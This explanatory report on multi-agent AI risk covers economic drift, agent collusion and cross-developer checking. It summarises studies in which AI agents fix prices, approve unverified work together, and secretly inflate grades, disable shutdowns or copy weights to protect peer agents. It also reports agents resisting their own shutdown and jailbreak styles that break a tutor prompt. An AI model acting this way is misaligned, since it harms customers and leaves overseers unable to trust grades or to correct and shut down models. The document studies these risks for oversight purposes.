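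Whether this proves that aligned agents can make a misaligned team depends on what an agent has to do to count as aligned. If it only has to do its own job properly, the claim is almost obviously true, since no agent in the team is responsible for checking the whole. If every agent is responsible for the team's final product, the agent that approved the misinformation was not aligned. Großmann, who argues that alignment does not carry over from individuals to groups, concedes that none of the studies he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The bargaining game is a cleaner example, because both agents can be completely faithful to their principals and still fail.

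Under either definition, developers who tested only single agents would have thought the team was safer than it was, because Opus 4.1 behaved well alone but worse in a team.

### The production web

Drift is the hardest of these harms to study, because it might take years and involve a whole economy. The best-known account of it is a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It goes like this:

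1. Competing software companies sell assistants that can do most of a manager's job.
2. Firms that don't use them fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts them.
3. The most automated firms trade with each other too quickly for people to follow, and eventually supply one another with everything they need. Critch calls them the production web.
4. Regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. Courts see no harm to consumers, because goods are plentiful and cheap.
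5. People finally agree that the firms are not acting in their interests, but by then they depend on them too much to shut them down.
6. The firms use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells the story three times with different details, but the ending is the same each time because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. In one version, the firms automate engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand better reports from the firms. But countries with looser rules attract more business and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

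Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going, whoever is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may even be easier than persuading one person to leave. Similarly, aligning one company or shutting it down might achieve little if another takes its place. Critch wants developers to give AI systems strong preferences against displacing people, but he thinks someone also has to reduce the competitive pressure.

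Critics object that the story is really about ordinary misalignment. The firms in it aim roughly to maximise production, which is not what their shareholders want. A firm run by an aligned system would also grow as fast as it could, but would then spend its wealth on what its owners cared about, including clean water.

Such a firm can look after people without falling far behind its competitors. Suppose two firms are each worth $100 million and earn 20% a year. One pays $1 million a year for its owners' needs, and the other reinvests everything. After 20 years, the first firm's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 48.8%, and it will never fall below 48.7%, because the fixed payment becomes a smaller fraction of the firm's wealth as the firm grows. By this calculation, competition alone would not force firms to let people starve.

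### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from companies to governments and culture. They argue that these institutions serve people fairly well partly because the institutions need people to function. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also just by being necessary. A coffee company, for example, needs customers with money, and most customers get their money by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and when the paper appeared, labour's share of income had been close to 60% for over a century.

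If AI does most of the work, less money will go to workers unless governments redistribute it, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens. These changes reinforce each other, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on influencing laws and public opinion.

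In a mild version of this future, people remain rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, and strong growth may make the change hard to notice. In a severe version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

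The argument depends on competition among the firms and states that use AI, and would hold even if they all bought it from one developer. Additional developers matter mainly because they make restraint harder. A sole supplier could require a person to approve every large decision by its agents. With five suppliers, a firm that found this too slow could buy from a supplier that didn't require it. But a sole supplier to the whole economy would have enormous power, so people could still lose control even without drift.

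### Whether aligned systems would warn people

If nearly everyone would lose from such a process, aligned systems ought to help stop it. They could warn their owners and negotiate an agreement to change course, perhaps much faster than human diplomats could. The high rate of truces among Mythos 5 agents gives this idea a little support, since the agents noticed a destructive conflict and found a way out of it.

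Critch has replied that owners might hear the warning and carry on anyway. In his scenario, an automated chief executive meets regularly with its board until the board decides that the meetings slow the company down too much. The system warns that the change will make it understand the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but none wants its own to slow down alone.

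This argument is stronger than the claim that firms can't afford to look after people, because consulting people may slow a firm's growth. As with the strategy-stealing assumption, a disadvantage that recurs every year does far more damage than a fixed cost.

Honest advice doesn't remove a firm's incentive to drop human checks. Suppose each of 100 firms can save $10 million by removing its last human checks, and each firm that does so causes $20 million of harm, spread equally over all 100. A firm that removes its checks bears only $0.2 million of the harm it causes, so it gains $9.8 million. If all 100 remove them, each bears $20 million of harm and ends up $10 million worse off. An aligned adviser would have to tell its owner that removing the checks is profitable whatever the other firms do, and that all of them would be better off if none did it.

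The owner then needs an agreement, and the advisers could help to draft one. The bargaining problem would remain, since each firm would like the others to make most of the sacrifices, and competition law may forbid some of the agreements the advisers propose. An agreement among owners could also leave out the people with most to lose. Someone who has lost a job and owns no shares may have nothing to bargain with, even with an excellent AI adviser. Project Deal suggests that people may not realise they are losing influence if each transaction seems fair.

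### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts the gradual scenarios for a different reason. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and ignore the protests, political movements and changes of attitude that could slow or reverse the process. How people react will also depend on what they expect, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause the run that ruins it. He uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI to arrive.

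The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that growing corporate influence over politics and culture would make this hard. In one version of Critch's story, people ask officials to shut down the production web, but governments cannot do it without a civil war. Jedlička is right, though, that neither account examines resistance in much detail, so both may make the decline look too smooth.

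Resistance might not make the outcome safer. Jedlička himself expects it could lead to serious social conflict, and a government that feared its rivals might suppress opposition to AI instead of slowing down. A strike works only while employers need workers, so people would also have to act early, when AI was still making most goods cheaper and the harm was still hard to see.

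## Collusion between agents and the effect of mixing developers

Agents that serve different principals can also do harm by cooperating. If the agents of five hotels all keep their prices high, every hotel earns more because travellers pay more. People who hope that rival developers' systems will restrain one another assume that such cooperation is harder between different models than between copies of one. Experiments give this assumption some support, but the benefit of mixing models depends heavily on what the agents have to agree about.

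### Collusion with and without messages

Collusion is cooperation between agents that benefits them or their tasks and that their principals, or the rules, did not allow. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that the usual definition for people also requires the colluders to gain at someone else's expense. Sometimes collusion harms the principal, as when an agent covers for another agent it was supposed to check. Price-fixing harms customers but makes money for the principals, who therefore have little reason to look for it.

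Explicit collusion involves an agreement reached by exchanging messages, whereas tacit collusion involves no agreement. For example, one hotel's agent might raise its price from $100 to $120, and the other hotels' agents might see this on a booking site and match it, each expecting that undercutting would start a price war. Investigators would have no messages to find, and competition law generally prohibits collusion only if there is an agreement. Tacit collusion can also look like useful cooperation, which Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem. Two delivery agents that avoid each other's streets, for instance, may be saving fuel or dividing up the market.

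Collusion is easier when a few parties deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish anyone who cheats. Agents that sell online often meet these conditions, since they can check a rival's price every minute and respond at once. But agents that don't exchange messages still have to settle on the same price or plan, and being alike helps them most with this.

### Focal points

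The economist Schelling explained how people coordinate without talking. Two strangers who must meet in a city but have not agreed where may both go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how well language models find focal points. They gave 16 models 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet, and asked each question 50 times. Any valid answer was accepted in one version, while in the others the model had to match another player's answer or avoid it. About 300 people answered the same questions. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

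| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of a model agree largely by default, since they match 58% of the time even when they aren't trying to. But the models also adjust to the task. They chose the number 1 only 6% of the time when any positive number would do, compared with 79% of the time when they had to match.

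Mixing models lowered the matching rate from 72% to 52%, which is still well above the rate for people. Some of the mixed pairs came from the same developer, so the rate across developers may be a little lower. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) also found that models from the same family coordinate better. Giving a model more time to reason did not improve coordination. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option in a list, although the researchers had shuffled the list.

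### Why an agent would keep its price high

Finding the same price is not enough, because each seller can gain by undercutting the others. Suppose a hotel earns $20,000 a week while all the hotels keep prices high, $34,000 in a week when it alone undercuts, and $8,000 a week after the others retaliate. (The proportions come from a simulated market in Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.) Let δ be how much the hotel's agent values a dollar next week compared with a dollar now. If retaliation is certain and permanent, keeping the price high is better when

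20/(1 − δ) > 34 + 8δ/(1 − δ), or δ > 14/26 ≈ 0.54.

An agent that cares only about this week has a δ of 0 and undercuts, while an agent with a δ of 0.95 does not. If rivals notice an undercut only with probability m, the threshold becomes 14/(14 + 12m). It rises from 0.54 when they notice every undercut to 0.82 when they notice one in four, because cheating is then more likely to go unpunished.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions of this kind for two sellers and tests them with AI agents. In most experiments, every agent ran the same 32-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek built on a Qwen base. The agents set prices for up to 1,000 rounds and could not send messages. Keppo and colleagues used instructions to make agents patient or impatient, and ran each version of the experiment ten times. Two sellers who competed fully would charge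 $1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge $1.92.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one doesn't | $1.58 | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
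| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

The number of sellers probably matters less than the last rows suggest. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, but the competitive price falls as sellers join the market. By their demand formula, it is about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The agents charged 46%, 23% and 15% more than those prices, so even five sellers kept prices noticeably high, although they never settled on a stable price.

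The formula may also help explain why three sellers charged more than two sellers did. With three sellers, the monopoly price is exactly $2.00, and a round number makes a good focal point.

### Differences that break collusion and differences that steady it

Unequal patience and unequal data both weaken the threat that keeps prices up. An impatient agent undercuts because it gives little weight to a future price war, and its patient rival has to lower its own price in response. An agent that can't see its rival's prices can't punish a price cut. In one run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 and didn't respond to the rival's attempts to raise prices. The rival then settled at $1.55 to take some of the other agent's customers.

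Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with Q-learning, an older algorithm that learns by trial and error which price is most profitable. Prices stayed 2% to 8% above the competitive level and never settled. The language model held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning algorithm kept switching between prices and did not respond.

A difference in size did not weaken the threat, since both models were patient and could see each other's prices, but it did lead them to take different roles. In one run the larger model chose a price early and rarely changed it, while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed. They took more than twice as many rounds to reach a stable price as two large models did, but the price was almost as high.

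None of these differences depends on who developed the model. If two hotels use models from rival developers but give them the same instructions and buy data from the same supplier, their agents would have most of what they need to collude. Two hotels with the same model but different instructions might compete. The larger and smaller models in the experiment came from the same family, so that result provides little evidence about mixing developers.

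Stronger models may also collude more, even when the agents differ. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents raised prices by 57%. The increase was still 36% when the agents were unequally patient and 42% when they had unequal data. Telling two patient agents to avoid collusion brought their prices down almost to cost, but a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to give that instruction.

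### Four developers in one market

Lee directly tested the effect of mixing developers, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-nano and a DeepSeek model. In each market, four agents sold similar products for 200 rounds without communicating. Lee ran every market with four agents from one developer, every market with two agents from each of two developers, and a market with one agent from each of the four.

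In unmixed markets, Claude agents gained 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents gained none of it, but customers did not benefit, because the GPT agents' prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than unmixed ones. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than unmixed markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with models from all four developers was significantly less collusive than the average unmixed market. Lee notes that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who paired models from three developers in a different kind of market, also found that mixed pairs colluded about as much as unmixed ones.

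Gemini's effect resembles that of the larger model in the earlier experiment. It started with the highest price, and its rivals settled a few cents below. Once prices were stable, it responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Claude started lower and followed its rivals down. Leading on price left Gemini's firm with lower earnings than the firms using Claude or DeepSeek. A real firm in that position might change its instructions or switch models, so the arrangement could be less stable than it looks over 200 rounds.

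These were the developers' cheapest models, and Lee set their reasoning as low as possible. Stronger models might behave differently, but the experiment still shows that having several developers in a market does not reliably keep prices down. A regulator would need to know which models the sellers use and how those models behave together.

### When agents can talk

Agents from at least one developer readily make explicit agreements to collude. In August 2026, Anthropic's multi-agent experiments included a pricing game in which three to eight Claude agents competed. All had the same costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent warned the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

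When the agents had no private channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but identical prices alone are weak evidence of it, because fierce competition between sellers with the same costs would also lead to identical prices, though much lower ones.

Agents from different developers can also reach explicit agreements, though one may refuse. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models a secret advantage in four-player games, such as a bluffing card game. They offered either a private channel or exclusive hints, and told the models that the advantage was unfair to the other players. A model that accepted could invite one partner. Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused.

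Claude's refusals prevented many alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted the private channel every time, but only 30% of its acceptances led to an alliance, because it often invited Claude. With the hints, only 3% did. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred other partners, and nearly all its alliances went ahead. A single refusal may therefore do little to protect people if an agent can ask someone else, which these agents could not do. Claude also accepted the private channel every time when Zeng and Rudzicz described it neutrally, without calling it unfair.

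### A quiz for up to 128 copies

In 2026, agents from one developer, OpenAI, coordinated without permission on at least two occasions. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, built a game to find out how such collusion grows with the number of copies. It works like this:

1. Copies of a model take a four-question quiz about construction jobs in different US states. The correct answers are random numbers, so no model can know them from training.
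2. Each copy's private notes contain two of the four answers.
3. The rules forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's.
4. All the copies can write on a shared wiki, but it has no search or list of pages. A copy can read a page only by typing its exact title.

Two copies can therefore share an answer only if they think of the same title. The researchers measured how often a copy that lacked an answer got it right after reading it on another copy's page. Across five models, this collusion rate averaged 17% with two copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128.

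Larger groups collude more because a copy searching for an answer needs only one copy that has it to have used the same title. Suppose each copy with the answer has a 30% chance of using a popular title. Half the copies that need the answer look under that title, and the other half look under titles nobody uses. Then 15% of searches succeed when one copy has the answer, and 47% succeed when eight do. Beyond eight, the rate barely rises because half the searches always fail.

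Tests on pairs of copies predicted the collusion rate in groups of up to 16 with a typical error of about two percentage points. In larger groups, most models colluded more often than predicted, partly because copies responded to what many others had already written. When the researchers showed pairs of Gemma 3 27B copies a page from a game with 64 copies, the share that posted their own answers rose from 20% to 63%. A developer that tests only two copies could therefore underestimate how often a hundred will collude.

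### Mixing two models in the quiz

Tan and colleagues also mixed Google's Gemma 3 27B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Gemma copies usually chose one title and Qwen copies another. The probability of choosing the same title was 0.64 for two Gemma copies, 0.30 for two Qwen copies, and 0.054 for a Gemma copy and a Qwen copy.

In an even mix, two randomly chosen copies are both Qwen a quarter of the time, both Gemma a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. They choose the same title with probability

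0.25 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.054 + 0.25 × 0.64 ≈ 0.26.

The two unmixed groups have match rates of 30% and 64%, an average of 47%, so mixing nearly halves the chance of a match. The chance falls further with more models. If five models each matched their own copies 47% of the time and each other's copies 5.4% of the time, two random copies from an even mix would match about 14% of the time.

Mixing developers reduced the collusion rate by less than it reduced the chance of a match. Evenly split groups of four, eight and 16 copies colluded 15, 11 and 6 percentage points less, respectively, than the average of the unmixed groups. The benefit shrinks in larger groups because each model's copies mostly find one another and behave like a smaller group of their own. For example, in a mix of four Qwen and four Gemma copies, the Qwen copies colluded 40% of the time, compared with 37% for four Qwen copies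 alone.

Mixing two models might therefore do little to reduce collusion in very large groups. Qwen colluded 87% of the time with 128 copies and 78% with 64. If half of the 128 copies were Gemma and the two models didn't collude with each other, the Qwen copies would probably still collude about 78% of the time. The effect also depends on which model is being replaced. With 16 copies, the even mix colluded about as often as Qwen alone, so replacing half of an all-Gemma group with Qwen would reduce collusion, but replacing half of an all-Qwen group with Gemma would not.

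Both models are open-weight and small by 2026 standards. Nobody has shown that the leading developers' best models would choose such different titles. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, different models trying to give the same answer succeeded about half the time, but the questions were simple and had famous answers, so the models had fewer ways to differ than they would when choosing an obscure page title.

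### Collusion that survives a newcomer

A company that catches two agents colluding might replace one of them with a rival developer's model. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two agents checked code and then judged each other's work. Each was allowed to approve the other's work only after reading its complete log, but the logs were far too long to send, so following the rules meant rejecting everything. The agents earned a reward for judging correctly whether the work was sound, so approving usually earned them more than rejecting. After several rounds, many pairs began approving each other's work from short summaries.

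Cahyono then replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer that had no memory of the earlier rounds. When the newcomer came from a different developer and the rewards continued, the pair resumed colluding within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. When the newcomer was the same model as the remaining agent, the pair did so in 43 of 60 runs, so changing developer did not clearly reduce collusion. Pairs of newcomers from two developers began colluding in 38 of 90 runs, which suggests the remaining agent's experience made collusion more likely.

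Whether collusion returned still depended partly on which models the company combined, as in Lee's markets. It returned in 13 of 30 runs when GPT-6 Luna and Gemini replaced each other's partners, but in 56 of 60 runs with a DeepSeek agent on either side.

Having to guess a title protected mixed groups from collusion in the quiz. In this game, the agents already had a channel and only two choices, and the reward favoured the same choice for both. Mixing developers can stop agents from finding each other, but it helps much less once they have met and have the same incentive.

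The agents' behaviour was also fairly mild. The rule was impossible to follow, and Cahyono accepts that relying on summaries began as a reasonable adaptation. When complete logs became available, the colluding agents read them, and they approved deliberately faulty work in only two of 135 cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can keep up a shared habit of breaking a rule, but weak evidence that they would help each other hide sabotage.

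Removing the reward worked better than changing the model. Without the reward, no newcomer approved unverified work, although the remaining agent often still did. Cahyono tested this only with newcomers of the same model. Pairs that stayed together kept colluding in 56% to 100% of rounds, depending on the model, even after being told that the rewards had stopped.

### Common protocols, memory and ability

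Mixing developers protects people in the quiz mainly because a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy rarely look in the same place. A directory of pages would remove that obstacle, and so would a standard protocol that lets agents find and message each other. Businesses want such protocols because their agents need to find partners to trade with. Drexler's proposal to limit communication between systems would keep the obstacle in place, but competing companies have little reason to adopt it. A standard protocol could at least leave a record of explicit agreements, though tacit collusion involves no such agreements to record.

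Long memory makes collusion easier to sustain. An agent needs to remember past prices to notice that a rival has cheated, and past dealings to know which partners cooperate. In Cahyono's experiment, erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every pair when the rewards also stopped. When only one part of the memory was erased, such as the messages or the agents' private reflections, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and erased part. Companies are unlikely to erase everything routinely, because an agent that forgets its work is less useful.

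*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models struggled to coordinate with independently developed partners even in simple games, partly because they reasoned badly about what the partner believed. In November, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, found that newer models did better when asked to write programs that would cooperate with unfamiliar partners. These models could test and revise their programs, which the earlier study had not allowed, so the improvement may not be due entirely to better models.

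One of the games was Yokai, a cooperative card game. Programs trained with a standard method scored 7.5 with their usual partner and 1.6 with a partner from a separate training run. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 with their usual partner and 7.3 with an unfamiliar one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scored 4.9 and 4.7. Chirra and colleagues report that programs written by different developers' models also worked well together. If models can write programs that cooperate with almost any partner, differences between the models' habits will do less to protect people from collusion.

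However, the researchers had asked for cooperation in these games, and a model that cooperates well when asked will not necessarily collude. In the quiz, more capable models did not collude more. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule against sharing answers. When Tan and colleagues removed the rule, its copies settled on one page title and colluded 55% of the time.

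## Using one developer's model to check another's

AI agents produce far more work than people can read, so developers and their customers use other models to check it. A model may grade another's answers during training, test it before release, or monitor an agent's actions and flag problems. But a checker that shares an agent's faults will tend to miss them, and copies of one model may cover for each other. Using a rival developer's model as the checker seems to address both problems. For example, a company could have a Google model check its Anthropic agents. How well this works depends on how different the two models are and how much one developer will let another's model see.

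### What a second checker adds

If two checkers each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of r, the earlier formula for joint failures reduces to

p² + rp(1 − p).

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, then 4% of faults get past both checkers when r is 0 and 12% do when r is 0.5. The second checker therefore catches 80% of the faults the first one missed when r is 0, but only 40% when r is 0.5.

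| Each checker misses | Both miss, r = 0 | Both miss, r = 0.2 | Both miss, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 7.2% | 12% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Correlation between checkers' misses matters more as the checkers improve. Cutting each checker's miss rate from 20% to 1% makes joint misses 400 times rarer if the misses are independent, but only about 24 times rarer if their correlation is 0.5. Two excellent but similar checkers may therefore be much less safe together than their individual records suggest.

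A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions and either can stop the agent, two independent checkers will stop 9.75% of harmless actions. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, they will stop 7.4%. Similar checkers therefore interrupt less work but catch fewer faults.

### Judges that favour similar models

A model that grades other models' answers is called a judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They asked 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once with multiple-choice options and once without. Nine judges then decided whether the free-text answers were right, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model's mistakes were to each judge's. With every judge, more similar models got higher marks, and the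 average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84.

Some of that correlation is justified, because accurate models should get high marks and also tend to resemble accurate judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, so similarity still accounted for 12% to 42% of the remaining variation in marks. The effect was generally weaker for the larger judges, but it didn't disappear. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had got 41% right on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

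The bias can arise without anything like loyalty, because a judge marks its own mistakes as correct when another model repeats them. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others and found that it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. Suppose a judge gets 80% of questions right, and a weaker model gets 60% right and misses every question the judge misses. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge will mark 72% of the weaker model's answers correct, including 12% that are wrong. A stronger model that gets 90% right, including everything the judge gets right, will lose marks whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. With the same rate of matching mistakes, it will score 86%.

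The second half of this example is more worrying for oversight, because people will want help checking models that are more capable than any checker they trust. A judge that relies only on its own knowledge can't distinguish an answer better than its own from a mistake.

### Why leaving out the judge's family is not enough

Leaderboards that use a model as a judge often leave it out of the ranking, and a stricter rule would leave out every model from its developer. Neither rule deals with other developers' models that resemble the judge. Suppose a judge gets 80% of questions right and marks an answer correct when it matches its own. Two models from other companies each get 60% right and miss every question the judge misses. If one gives the judge's wrong answer on 60% of the questions the judge misses, and the other always gives a different wrong answer, the judge will score the first at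 72% and the second at 60%.

The Google and Writer models made nearly identical mistakes, so company names are also a poor guide to how similar two models are. It is safer to measure how similar their mistakes are. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing each judge's marks for each model with verified answers, which works only on tasks with known answers.

Goel and colleagues used open-weight models from 2024 as judges, and newer models may be less biased. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from 2026 still share many mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. But they measured whether judges make the same mistakes as each other, which doesn't show whether judges favour models like themselves.

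Differences also help when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues had small models label examples and trained larger models on those labels. Across 12 pairs, the larger model improved more on tasks where the two were less alike, probably because the small model had learned things that the large one had not. A developer might therefore get more from a rival's weak model than from a weak model of its own, at least for teaching facts and skills.

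### Checkers that shield other models

These judges pass bad work because they don't recognise that it is bad. A checker could also recognise a fault and hide it, in which case greater accuracy would not help. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports such behaviour in eight models from six developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Peer-preservation means that a model acts to protect another model from shutdown without being asked.

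*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the experiments, which were set at a fictional company called OpenBrain. One agent, the critic, had an ordinary task that, done properly, would lead to another agent's shutdown. In one scenario the critic graded the other agent's work, which was bad enough to fail. In another it had to clear files from a server that held the other agent's weights. The critic also learned, usually from a company file, how well the two had worked together.

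Some critic models raised failing grades, and others changed a setting to prevent the shutdown or copied the weights to another server. Some graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97%. These figures are among the highest, and results varied widely between models. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 misreported results and tampered with shutdowns at moderate rates but never copied weights.

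All the models protected other agents to some extent, even those that had been uncooperative, but they protected cooperative agents more. The experiments varied the other agent's past behaviour, and the results don't show whether its developer mattered. Dietrich writes that the effect is much stronger when models share an identity, but gives no measurement of this. A company with Claude agents therefore can't conclude from this research that a Gemini monitor would be more impartial than a Claude one. The company has some reason to doubt that it would be, since models from all six developers protected other agents.

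Adding a checker may also change the behaviour of the agent it checks. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it knew of another agent and in 1% when it didn't. In a separate experiment, Yang found in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* that knowing about another agent raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43%.

### Staged scenarios and open refusals

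Critics suspect that the set-up produced these results. anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* reports their argument that the models may have recognised a simulation and played along. Potter has replied that the team never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect each other. This answers one objection, but a model that is only playing a role may still behave the same way in a real company if the situation looks similar.

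Earlier research gives the critics a better argument. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind traced much of the self-preservation in previous experiments to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was, and that the behaviour almost vanished without that wording. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, says her team's prompts contained no such language. When her team ran the file-copying scenarios in two software tools that companies use to build agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights, although the scenarios were still fictional.

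Copying weights is also harder to interpret than raising a grade, because a cautious assistant might save any valuable file that was about to be deleted, especially if it suspected a mistake. Repeating the scenario with an equally valuable customer database would show how much of the behaviour depends on the file being an AI's weights.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the same models, compared grading when a low grade would lead to an agent's shutdown with grading when it would lead to a human employee's dismissal. The four models in this part of the study protected people and agents to a similar extent. This counts against the idea that AI systems side with each other against humans. It fits better with the original team's suggestion, quoted in Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026), that models may have "a general aversion to causing perceived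 harm to other agents". It also suggests that choosing a monitor from another developer would not remove the problem, because a model that protects the job of a person it has no connection to might also protect a rival developer's agent.

The replication confirmed that models protected cooperative partners more, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it repeated its tests of Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had updated the model.

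The term "peer-preservation" also covers behaviour that varies greatly in danger. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. Kahn calls this overt peer-preservation and discusses it alongside other models' secret tampering. The replication recorded refusals separately, and Yang likewise distinguishes models that refuse on principle from those that override an instruction and those that comply.

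Whether a checker openly refuses to grade agents or secretly passes bad ones matters more for oversight than how many agents are affected. If it refuses to grade 30 of 100 agents, its owner knows which 30 still need checking, but if it secretly passes 30 that should have failed, the owner believes that all 100 grades are sound. Dietrich argues that an open refusal lets people reconsider or overrule the objection, but adds that a model which puts its own ethical judgement above an instruction is harder to control. A monitor that refuses during an emergency could also delay people when they need to act quickly.

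Owners can try to remove a checker's reasons for protecting another agent. Dietrich proposes deleting model names from the records that a supervising model reads, but he has not yet tested this. Hiding the agents' shared history would probably also help, since past cooperation mattered in the experiments. A company could avoid telling the checker what happens to agents that fail, and have a person or a fixed rule act on the grade. But the critics in these experiments often learned the consequences by reading company files, so a checker with wide access to those files might find out anyway.

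### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Developers can also test a rival's model themselves. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, then published the results at the same time. OpenAI (2025) describes the exercise as the first of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

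OpenAI tested the Claude models through the interface available to any paying customer, although both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI could usually read the models' reasoning. This access lets a tester study how a model behaves in invented situations, but not inspect its weights or training data.

One of OpenAI's tests is good evidence that a rival's model can have different weaknesses. OpenAI told models to act as a maths tutor and never give away full solutions, then tried to persuade them to do so. The two best models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4, tended to fail on different prompts. o3 was more likely to fail on appeals to authority or kindness, such as a blind student who needed help. Sonnet 4 resisted those but was more likely to fail when the user claimed that the rules had changed during the conversation. But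 six of the seven models tested failed on the hardest prompt, a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor. A second model would have caught many of the first one's failures, but probably not its failure on that prompt.

The scheming tests gave less evidence of variety between developers. OpenAI ran each model 100 times in each of 13 situations designed to tempt it to lie or cheat. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, and the two companies' models differed very little overall. OpenAI had developed most of these situations by looking for ones in which its own smaller models misbehaved. Such tests probably favor a rival's models, so Claude models might have done worse in situations designed around their own weaknesses.

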